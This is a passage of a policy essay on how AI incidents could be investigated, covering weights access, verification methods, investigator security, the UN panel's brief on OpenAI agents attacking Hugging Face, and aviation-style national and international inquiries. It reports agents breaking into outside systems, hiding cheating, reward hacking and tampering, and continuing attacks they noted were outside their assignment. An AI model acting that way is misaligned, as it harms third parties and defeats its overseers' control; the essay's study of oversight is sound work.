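With the weights alone, investigators could not answer any causal question that the lower levels of access leave open. The finished model's weights do not include the training data or the saved states from earlier in training, so investigators could not use them alone to repeat Anthropic's retraining experiment. They would also need many AI chips, the developer's software for running the model, and the tools the agent used on the night of the incident, all of which the developer already has in working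 order.

If the body's copy of the weights leaked or were stolen, nobody could get it back, and whoever had it could run the model without any safeguards. Investigators could avoid most of this risk by working on the developer's premises, under limits like those of managed access in nuclear inspections. They would choose the experiments and see the full results, while the weights stayed on the developer's machines.

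However, the company controls those machines. It could watch the experiments and prepare its defense, cut the team's computing time, or quietly substitute a better-behaved model. Substitution is the most serious risk, but investigators can test for it. If the developer deposited a hash of the weights when it began using the model, investigators can compare it with a hash of the file the company has just loaded. They can also feed in part of the original transcript and measure the probability the model assigns to each recorded word. The model that wrote the transcript should assign fairly high probabilities to its own words, while a different model will usually assign lower ones.

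A copy of the weights makes sense if the developer is obstructing the inquiry, is about to close, or belongs to a government under suspicion. Even then, the company could encrypt the weights, store them with a third party, and split the key so that neither the company nor the body could open the file alone. The same arrangement would have suited OpenAI's locked model, keeping it out of use while allowing it to be run later in a closed environment.

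If anyone can download the model's weights, investigators can too. They would then need the exact version, settings and instructions from the person who ran the model, who may be much harder to find than a developer.

### Can a company prove something without revealing its secrets?

Some researchers hope that technology could replace much of this access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check each other's AI work, including whether a test used the right model. One tool it describes is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides what it is processing even from the machine's owner. The developer would load its weights, the investigators would load their tests, and only the agreed results would come out.

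An enclave like this would suit an incident investigation very well. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions to be available soon but doubted that existing chips could resist attack by a well-resourced government. That level of security may be enough for an ordinary company with no wish to cheat, but not for a dispute between the United States and China, where each side would suspect the other of having broken the chip's security.

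Investigators could also repeat part of a company's recorded work in a data center that both sides trust and check whether the results match. This could expose a false log, but it needs a building, chips and staff that rival governments would all accept. Comparing the results is also technically difficult because a model can give slightly different answers to the same question.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checking. The first is security features inside AI chips. The next two use separate devices, one to intercept data moving between chips and the other to measure things such as power use. The last three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider the first three layers potentially strong but expect that cheats could get around them until research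 makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the truth and how loyal they are to those hiding it.

More fundamentally, the design is poorly suited to incident investigation because it covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, such as training a leading model. The island bank's agent ran for one night and might have used a tiny part of one data center's capacity, so its activity wouldn't be noticeable in the building's power readings. Chip features that log each job could help, but only if they were already running on the machines the agent used.

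An international body could start now with supervised work on the developer's premises, dated hashes, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. It could also use existing enclaves for low-stakes tests, mainly to gain experience. Data intercepts, power sensors and shared data centers are still research projects for this purpose. Scher and Thiergart similarly find that most of the methods they discuss need years of development, but that physical access can often replace them. Governments therefore cannot postpone the debate over access until better technology arrives.

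### Investigators are a security risk too

Companies have good reason to worry about outsiders with this much access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had targeted it twice in the first half of the year. In March, they stole a key for running public AI models at a developer's expense and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. The key was on a researcher's personal cloud server, behind a login check that had silently stopped working.

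In May, attackers who were apparently financially motivated probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to advanced models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished test data, including some output from sensitive models, accessible through its public website. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same page, but METR believes they never discovered the flaw.

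METR believes that nobody got hold of sensitive information in March or May. Its precautions probably helped in March, because the researcher whose server the attackers entered had no access to private models or confidential data. METR sorts its material into four levels, from published results to secrets such as training methods and internal incidents, and keeps the two most sensitive levels behind barriers. In May, some sensitive material had ended up in a database meant for less sensitive data, a mistake that categories alone cannot prevent.

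An international body would be a more attractive target because it would hold files from several competing developers. It should leave original records with the developer where it can and take only hashes and the extracts that support its findings. Each case should have its own team and storage, so that one stolen password does not open every file. Investigators also need accounts that run models without the usual safety filters, which a thief could use to attack others. These accounts should work only from the developer's premises, have a spending limit, and expire when the inquiry ends. METR's stolen key had no spending limit because the credits were free, and staff did not notice the theft at first because they were used to heavy, erratic use.

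## Could an expert panel find the cause without investigative powers?

An expert panel doesn't need passwords, model weights or office space at the developer, so it avoids most of the security risks of an inspection. But it has to rely on evidence that other people collected. This approach has had one real trial with an AI incident so far. On September 21, 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

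### What the panel is for

The UN General Assembly created the panel in resolution 79/325 and appointed its 40 members. Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, reported that their terms run until February 11, 2029. Citizen Portal reported that they are unpaid and serve in a personal capacity. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists people from universities, companies, civil society and governments. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helps lead the AI safety organization LawZero, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

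The *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's job as documenting where scientists agree and disagree, in a form useful to governments but without telling them what to do. The panel writes an annual report and short briefs on new developments. Military AI is outside its mandate. That complicates work on incidents, because nobody may know at first whether an army was behind one.

UN staff support the panel but do not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings, according to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). This protects the panel from pressure by UN officials, but the panel still depends on companies for facts.

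### Where the evidence came from

The brief came out two months after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack and 26 days after OpenAI and METR published their reports. On the web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel lists its sources as disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. It does not mention any interviews, private records or experiments of its own.

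| What the panel reported | Who had the evidence | OpenAI's influence over it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Limited, because Hugging Face had its own logs and published first |
| About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | METR, using OpenAI's records | OpenAI supplied the records and set the dates |
| Agents hid attempts to cheat, and some gave up their own reward to help the group | METR, partly from the agents' written reasoning | OpenAI also decided which passages METR could publish |
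| The agents' misconduct began in May | OpenAI | Complete, because METR's inquiry excluded the earlier training |
| Agents also compromised an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI | Complete, for the same reason |
| OpenAI's test lacked basic cybersecurity precautions | Mostly OpenAI, which described the alerts its staff missed | OpenAI chose what to disclose |

Only the break-in at Hugging Face had a witness outside OpenAI with its own records. METR's work deserves considerable trust because it contradicted OpenAI on important points, but the panel had no other source against which to check METR's counts. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) gives METR's counts of agents and messages as part of the panel's account. Readers who have also seen these numbers in METR's work might think that two investigations agree, but the panel only repeated METR's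 counts.

### What the panel concluded

Bengio said in the press release that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that this summer "all three came together in a real system". The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own.

The panel's immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". It is more worried about training, because it thinks today's methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules they have recognized and hide what they did. It attributes this behavior partly to reward hacking, where a model earns its training reward in a way the designers did not intend, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the system that awards the reward.

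The panel separates these findings from what might happen with more capable agents. It argues that stopping this attack does not show that humans could stop a stronger system. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but does not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. This position is defensible, and the panel seems to have wanted to avoid causing panic. The next day, Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reported that the panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric.

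The press release's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is less careful. The attack happened in an internal security test, mostly with a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so it reveals little about the safeguards on products. The panel also had no way to check OpenAI's claims about how well those safeguards work.

The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but makes no recommendations. In the press release, however, one member, Qinghua Lu, called for developing new safeguards.

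### Misaligned agents or a careless company?

The most direct criticism came from three AI policy researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They say OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak or unenforced, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result.

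The critics object to phrases in the brief such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is the software store that crashed), because they think this wording shifts blame from the company to the model. They also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as a guide to motives. The panel says that words like "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind, but the critics think it forgets this elsewhere, as when it writes that agents "willingly" took risks for the group. The critics would rely more on corporate liability, which the panel discusses but warns raises difficult questions about causation and reasonable care.

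Others read the incident similarly. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* points out that the agents used largely familiar hacking techniques, though the company sells security services and has an interest in that diagnosis. Salvaggio (2026) had made a related complaint about the panel's July report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*.

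Part of this argument is about the word "misaligned", which AI researchers usually apply to a model when training has produced behavior that its developers did not want. By that definition, if OpenAI's training rewarded agents for breaking into places, as its own review found, then OpenAI made the model misaligned. The panel accepts this in its note on wording, where it attributes the agents' behavior to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".

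The two explanations still lead to different remedies. If the test setup was mainly responsible, a sealed network, solvable tasks and enforced rules should prevent a repeat. If training left a tendency that remains after those fixes, the model could cause similar trouble for a customer with good security.

The published evidence was enough to show that OpenAI's failures contributed to the attack. OpenAI reported that its staff missed warnings and let the tests continue. An effective barrier between the agents and the internet would have prevented the attack, whatever the agents were inclined to do.

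Some evidence also pointed to a problem in the model. METR found that many agents wrote that the attack was outside their assignment but carried on anyway. The critics are right to be cautious about such text, and Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation of its own incidents that relied on it. But investigators can use written reasoning without assuming that the agent is thinking, by testing whether the text predicts what the agent does next and whether changing the text changes the behavior.

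Nobody outside OpenAI could measure how much the training contributed, because OpenAI had locked the main model and METR's terms excluded both the training and the safeguards. The panel could therefore say that both explanations were partly true, but not which mattered more. Four kinds of evidence would help to decide:

- **The same model in a better test.** Investigators could give it solvable tasks and an explicit ban on leaving the network. If the attacks stopped, the setup was probably the main cause.
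- **Other companies' models in the same flawed test.** If most of them also attacked outside systems, OpenAI's training would be a less convincing explanation.
- **Versions of the model trained without the faulty rewards.** If they behaved much better, the rewards probably mattered.
- **Staff messages and interviews from June and July.** These could show who understood the alerts, whether anyone wanted to stop, and whether a deadline influenced the decision.

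Experts would still need this evidence to find the cause. An outside specialist told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, but acknowledged that they didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup. The critics' preferred remedy also requires the evidence, since a court could hardly decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care without learning what its staff knew. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve records, so some of the evidence may survive.

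The gaps probably also affected the brief's emphasis. METR had written at length about what the agents did, because OpenAI had agreed to let it study that, but no outsider had written anything comparable about OpenAI's managers. A panel that reads everything available will have far more to write about agents than about managers, even if none of its members is biased. By choosing what METR could examine, OpenAI influenced what the UN panel could explain a month later.

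### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Readers need to know about ties to donors before they can judge the brief, and they should not have to learn about them from a newspaper after publication. The ties do not prove that anyone changed a finding, and the brief is unflattering to OpenAI. It is also unclear which way such money would push, since a donor with a stake in an AI company might prefer a mild report, while one who pays for research on loss of control might welcome an alarming one.

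In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had already complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had named its funders without giving amounts, and that nobody could tell how it handled members' interests. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Oweke explains that governments agreed on a vague resolution because they could not settle the details. According to Citizen Portal, a UN official told reporters that the resolution requires safeguards against conflicts of interest, but the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the procedures themselves. At the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a meeting of all member states sets such rules.

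Governments can create conflicts as well. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised concerns about an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

Leading experts also hold overlapping roles. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, describes how Bengio chaired a report that the British government commissioned, joined the advisory board of a British funding program and leads a project that the program funds. Kahl accepts that each role could be properly governed, but found no sign that anyone reviews them together.

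A panel that relies on other people's evidence can also take on their conflicts of interest. Redwood Research, which supplied one of METR's three investigators, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of that money depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. The link is indirect, and Redwood's researcher helped write conclusions that OpenAI disputes, but a panel that relies on the work should disclose the link to its readers.

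### Rules for an incident panel

A panel that surveys the whole field each year can include a few people from industry, because its findings don't decide what happens to any single company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group, with a separate council for companies to give advice. That allowance would be too generous for a panel that has to judge one named company.

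No voting member of an incident panel should work for, own shares in or have recent income from the developer, the victim or a competitor. People with ties to competitors should be excluded because competitors would gain from a harsh finding and from seeing their rival's records. Engineers from all these companies could still testify. Governments could nominate people to a general list in advance, but the international body should choose who sits on each case. The states involved could object to a particular person, with reasons, but should have no veto.

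Before they see any evidence, panel members should publish a list of their employers, investments, grants and consulting work from the previous three years, with amounts. The list should include money that goes to a member's institute, since a researcher whose laboratory depends on one donor has much the same interest as one the donor pays directly. Outside groups that supply important evidence should make the same disclosures.

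Someone outside the panel should decide when a member has to step aside, and should publish the reasons. That member should leave the whole case, because the chapters of an incident report depend on each other. A member who sat out only the discussion of OpenAI's training could still influence the panel's view of its safeguards.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the people who know most about training AI agents. Paying panel members would help. Members of the UN panel have to earn their living elsewhere, often in a field that AI companies fund heavily. A six-month salary would let someone leave a consulting contract and work on the case full time.

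### A standing panel or one for each incident?

The UN panel was quick because it already existed. Oweke notes that the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each assessment and the UN's biodiversity panel about three, partly because so many people review the drafts. The UN panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Less scrutiny is acceptable for a timely summary of published research, but not for a finding that could cost a company billions of dollars in court.

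Creating a panel after an incident usually takes longer, since governments have to agree on its members and its questions. NASA avoided this delay when the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on February 1, 2003. It had decided years earlier which officials would serve on an investigation board, so the board began work that same day and reported in under seven months. An AI body could similarly keep a list of vetted experts and choose people for each case with the relevant knowledge, such as bank payments or computer forensics. The 40 members of the UN panel have a much wider range of expertise, but only some of them would be useful in any one investigation.

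The *Columbia* board also had to weigh a technical explanation against an organizational one. Foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and some engineers had asked for pictures of the damage but never got them. The board had the wreckage, internal emails and confidential interviews, and it ordered a test in which foam fired at a wing panel punched a large hole in it. It concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The UN panel had no comparable evidence for judging how much OpenAI's management and its model had each contributed to the incident.

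Panel members also need a right to disagree in public. The commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger* published an appendix by the physicist Richard Feynman, who had threatened to take his name off the report without it. Feynman showed that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. By contrast, three members of the WHO's panel on the origins of COVID-19 had their names removed from its report.

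The UN panel's mandate to document scientific disagreement is a good start, but Tucker and Dignum wrote in a July article that it was unclear how members settle the text when they cannot agree. An incident panel should let any member publish a signed dissent alongside the main report. Nobody should be able to edit the dissent except to remove security secrets, under the same rules that apply to everyone else's text.

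A standing panel would still be better at comparing cases. The UN panel points out that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Experts who read every investigation might notice that three companies had made the same mistake in training, which a panel appointed for one case would probably miss. Experts can also get governments to pay attention, as Bengio did by attending a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the brief came out.

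For a single incident, a panel is most useful while the investigation is still open. For example, METR and OpenAI gave different accounts of the altered records. Experts who read only the two published reports can suggest ways to reconcile those accounts. If they could send questions to investigators with access to OpenAI's systems, the investigators could find out which logs the graders had used and check them for alterations.

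## Could national investigators do the work under international rules?

National investigators could answer an expert panel's questions. When an airliner crashes, a national agency investigates under rules that 193 countries have accepted, and other countries with a stake in the crash send people to work alongside it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, normally sends nobody. This arrangement would be practical for AI because a national agency can ask its own courts to enforce a demand for records, and a government that would refuse foreign inspectors might let foreign investigators work with its own.

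### How aviation divides the work

The rules for investigating air accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that set up ICAO. The country where the aircraft came down leads the investigation and must quickly notify the country that registered the aircraft, the airline's home country, and the countries where it was designed and built. Each of these countries may appoint a representative, with technical advisers, who can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and attend the reading of the flight recorders. A country whose citizens died can send an expert to the site, but that expert sees only the facts that the lead country has approved for release.

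The lead country should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within 12 months. If it needs longer, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary. The other countries normally get 60 days to comment on the draft, and the lead country must either change the text or, if those countries wish, attach their comments.

Annex 13 makes prevention the only purpose of the investigation and leaves blame and liability to separate proceedings. Investigators must keep cockpit recordings and witness statements out of other proceedings unless a designated authority decides that disclosure matters more than the likely harm to future investigations. This gives a pilot who admits a mistake some assurance that the admission won't automatically go to a prosecutor.

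The right to take part also gives countries a way to disagree. Ethiopia led the investigation after an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. It sent the flight recorders to France to be read, although the United States, where Boeing is based, has one of the best laboratories in the world. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part and accepted that Boeing's flight-control software had contributed to the crash. But it thought Ethiopia's final report included too little about how the crew had responded. It complained that Ethiopia had not properly included its comments, and published them itself. Readers can compare the two accounts and know that both agencies had seen the evidence.

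### The state that fired the missiles

On January 8, 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied this for three days before admitting it. Because the plane crashed in Iran, Iran led the investigation into the actions of its own armed forces.

Annex 13 calls for investigators to read the flight recorders without delay. Iran kept them for six months before French specialists read them in Paris, with the other countries' experts present. The final report, in March 2021, blamed an air defense crew that misidentified the airliner after failing to realign its equipment. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, objected that the report described the crew's errors without explaining the conditions that allowed them, such as why Iran had left its airspace open to civilian flights while it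 expected an American attack. Iran's civil investigators had to rely largely on the military's own account of the launch.

So the rules got the recorders read and a report published, but they did not produce a credible investigation of the root cause. In 2023, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice over its responsibility.

The lead country can avoid such a conflict by delegating the investigation, as Ukraine did after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over its territory in 2014. The Netherlands, which had lost 196 people, took over. Ukraine had good reasons to delegate, since Russian-backed fighters held the crash site and Ukraine wanted the world to believe the result. Annex 13 does not require delegation, so Iran did not have to do the same.

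### ICAO investigates Belarus

ICAO occasionally investigates incidents itself. On May 23, 2021, Belarusian air traffic controllers told the crew of a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius that there might be a bomb on board. Belarus sent up a fighter jet, the plane landed in Minsk, and police arrested an opposition journalist, Roman Protasevich, and his companion. Four days later, ICAO's governing council ordered a fact-finding investigation under Article 55 of the Chicago Convention, which covers obstacles to international air travel. It did not use Annex 13 because nothing had crashed.

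In their first report, in January 2022, ICAO's investigators found that the bomb threat was deliberately false but could not identify who was responsible. Belarus had told them that the controller who handled the flight had not returned from leave and that it did not know where he was. After the investigators obtained an account from the controller, who was in Poland, ICAO's revised report that July implicated senior Belarusian officials, and the council condemned Belarus.

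ICAO could not force Belarus to provide anything, but much of the evidence was elsewhere. The crew had flown on to Lithuania, the aircraft was registered in Poland, and the Swiss company that carried the emailed threat said publicly that the email was sent after the plane was diverted. An international body investigating an AI developer would have fewer outside sources, because one company may hold the only transcript, though a single engineer who had left the country could still tell it a lot.

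### Which country would lead an AI investigation?

Annex 13 assumes that the damage and the wreckage are in the same place. Its roles are harder to assign when an AI agent does harm far from where it runs.

| Role in aviation | Closest role in an AI incident | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Country where the aircraft came down, which leads | Country of the victim | It has the damage, but usually not the transcripts |
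| Country that registered the aircraft | None | No country keeps a register of agents |
| Airline's home country | Country of the business using the agent | That business may be the victim, or nobody may know who it is |
| Countries of design and manufacture | Country of the developer | It holds most of the evidence and may want to protect the company |
| Countries whose citizens died | Countries of other victims | Each may have its own attacked system and its own logs |
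| None | Country of the data center | Its courts can order a firm to keep records, but it may have no other connection with the case |

In the Medicare breach, Australia would lead the investigation as the victim's country, but the evidence about the cause would be with OpenAI in California. If the United States led, its investigators could get the records but would be examining one of the country's most valuable companies. This conflict of interest is milder than Iran's because the American government did not run the agent, but it would be the same if an army or intelligence service had.

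A group of agents can also give many countries a claim to lead the investigation. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had left messages on more than ten previously undisclosed websites, including a high school chemistry wiki and the personal sites of Polish tech workers. If every affected country opened its own root-cause investigation, the same few engineers would have to answer the same questions each time.

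Dividing the lead role between countries would make more sense. Each victim's country would establish what happened on its own systems, and the developer's country would run a single investigation into the cause. Investigators from the victims' countries would take part in that investigation with full access to the evidence, a stronger right than Annex 13 gave Canada. If a government ran the agent, another country or an international body should lead from the start. The data center's country would only have to preserve and copy records on request.

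For models with downloadable weights, the person who ran the agent matters more than the developer. Until investigators find that person, the victim's country would have to lead the investigation.

### What the European Union can demand

This division of work requires national agencies with enough power to do their part. The European Union has the broadest written powers over AI developers. Its AI Act covers companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, 12 days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack.

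The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office is investigating a serious risk at EU level, it can evaluate the model, appoint outside experts to help, and request access to the source code. A company that withholds information or access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover much of what METR lacked, but the rules for general-purpose models do not give the office a right to enter a developer's premises.

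Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

National authorities have stronger powers in one respect, since EU product-safety law lets them carry out unannounced inspections. Under the AI Act they can also obtain training data and, as a last resort, source code, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in education or the courts. Gardhouse and colleagues note that many agents will not count as high-risk and that the EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. One of the most useful rules for investigators therefore covers few systems so far. It bars a company from altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later search for causes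 until it has told the authorities about the incident. Companies will also have to keep such a system's logs for at least six months, but Anthropic took longer than that to discover its January incident.

A bigger gap is that the act generally exempts research and testing on models that a company has not yet put on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. The AI Office might argue that the case falls within its powers because a few agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, or because an attack on real systems was no longer just a test. OpenAI could reasonably dispute both arguments.

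It is unclear what the EU has done with these powers in the OpenAI cases. According to the OECD monitor's summary of the wiki takeover and the Hugging Face attack, the EU is investigating, but software wrote the summary and it names no agency or legal basis. Even if the AI Office is investigating, it has to share the work with national authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that AI agents blur the division between the office and those authorities and could slow intervention, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise they need.

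### What American officials asked for, and what they got

The United States has no general AI regulator, so officials used whatever powers they had. Between August and November 2026, at least eight groups of officials sent OpenAI demands, several of which overlapped.

| Who asked | What they wanted | Could they compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa | Preserved records, protection for whistleblowers and an end to the tests | Not by letter |
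| House members led by Greg Casar | Logs, and answers to 23 questions | No |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Answers on earlier containment failures and limits on outside investigators | Not by letter |
| Senator Josh Hawley | Answers to 16 questions | Not by letter |
| Alabama | Documents and written answers to 16 requests | Yes, by subpoena |
| California | Details of model security and incidents | Yes, by subpoena |
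| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents on safety incidents | Yes, by subpoena |
| Delaware | Information on the Hugging Face attack | Yes, by subpoena |

Of the requests from Congress, Representative Casar's came closest to one an investigator would make. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reported that Casar's group also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange it. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the letters, but neither released the logs. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar complained that Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized environment in the past year. He gave both companies until September 15 to improve their responses.

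The companies had a fair reason not to publish raw logs, which can contain working attack methods and other organizations' passwords. That reason doesn't explain why Anthropic did not answer a question about numbers. The members of Congress had written without a subpoena, so they could do little to get an answer.

Senators from both parties wrote to OpenAI in September. Hawley opened an investigation through a subcommittee on disaster management, and Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models' risks. OpenAI told reporters that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

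Subpoenas go further because a court can enforce them. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, requires OpenAI to provide every document about the July attack and the tests that led to it, the names of everyone involved, and records of any other break-ins by its agents. OpenAI must also preserve relevant records, report any it loses, explain who destroyed any that are missing and why, and add to its answers if it finds more. An international body could copy those four duties almost word for word.

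The rest of the subpoena shows that it was written for a consumer fraud case. Unless the office agrees otherwise, OpenAI has to supply documents as images of letter-sized pages, along with text files. At 500 words a page, a transcript of one million tokens would fill about 1,500 pages. Alabama does not ask to run the model or to watch a search. It does order OpenAI to identify every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety of its tests. An investigator would want to talk to those employees, but having their employer compile the list is unlikely to make them feel safe. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats were asking OpenAI in October to protect its whistleblowers.

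California's subpoenas are the first whose results became public, because the state sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

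These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI's spokesperson responded that California was singling out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that the company had engaged constructively with the state. The order of events is also disputed. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it, but according to OpenAI's own report, it learned from an alert from its monitoring tool.

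Still, if the state's description of the documents is right, a government with subpoena power had obtained less about the attack in its first months than METR got by invitation in six days. California wanted to establish whether OpenAI had broken the law, and a company facing penalties has a strong reason to hand over as little as its lawyers think they can defend. METR got more by accepting a narrow scope. The aviation rules exist largely to give investigators both wide scope and willing witnesses, which neither approach does.

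The other subpoenas are at an earlier stage. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the FTC. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, had also subpoenaed OpenAI by early November.

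### An American investigator modeled on the NTSB

In a September article for *The Guardian*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, argue that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They want Congress to create a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR.

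The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which serves as the model, has subpoena power but cannot fine anyone or order a company to change a design. It investigates, names a probable cause and makes recommendations. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers and airlines supply engineers to the investigation, but the board runs it and excludes their lawyers. The engineers bring knowledge of the aircraft, but their involvement also gives companies with a stake in the findings a part in the investigation.

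Arnold and Llerena would also limit the new body. It could open an investigation only after a clear trigger and would have to keep it tied to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies did not face duplicate inquiries. Giving one agency priority looks sensible after the autumn of 2026, but it should not shut out the others, because a state may still need to punish a company for lying to customers. "Tied to the incident" should cover the causes as far back as they go. If it covered only the dates of the attack, the body would miss the training in May that may have caused it.

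Independence is another weak point. President Trump dismissed one of the NTSB's five members in 2025, and other countries would trust an American report on an American developer less if the White House could replace the people who wrote it. Congress has not created such a body. Barmann noted that a comprehensive AI bill was still pending in November despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

This also matters to other countries. Even if Australia had a treaty right to join an American investigation of the Medicare breach, there would be no investigation of the right kind to join.

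### China and Britain

China gives its regulators wide access. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must cooperate with inspections, explain its training data and algorithms, and provide technical support. Since November 2025, operators of critical networks have had one hour to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have had four hours. They then have 30 days after dealing with the incident to submit an analysis of its cause and who was responsible.

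China's reporting rules are stricter on speed than any in Europe or the United States, but they are much less suited to a shared investigation. The authorities that receive the reports also police the companies, and they don't have to publish what they learn. A 2021 law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official permission. The generative AI rules also exclude models that companies don't offer to the public, so China and the EU both have their weakest rules for the kind of model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

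Britain has plenty of technical expertise but few powers to investigate AI incidents. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with developers, which gives it no right to investigate. The data protection regulator can demand information and inspect premises if an incident involves personal data. In England, a statutory body investigates safety failures in health care. It can enter premises and seize records, and it has a legal duty to protect what witnesses tell it. It could properly investigate an AI error that harmed hospital patients, but the same error at a bank might not get a proper investigation.

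### What an international body could add

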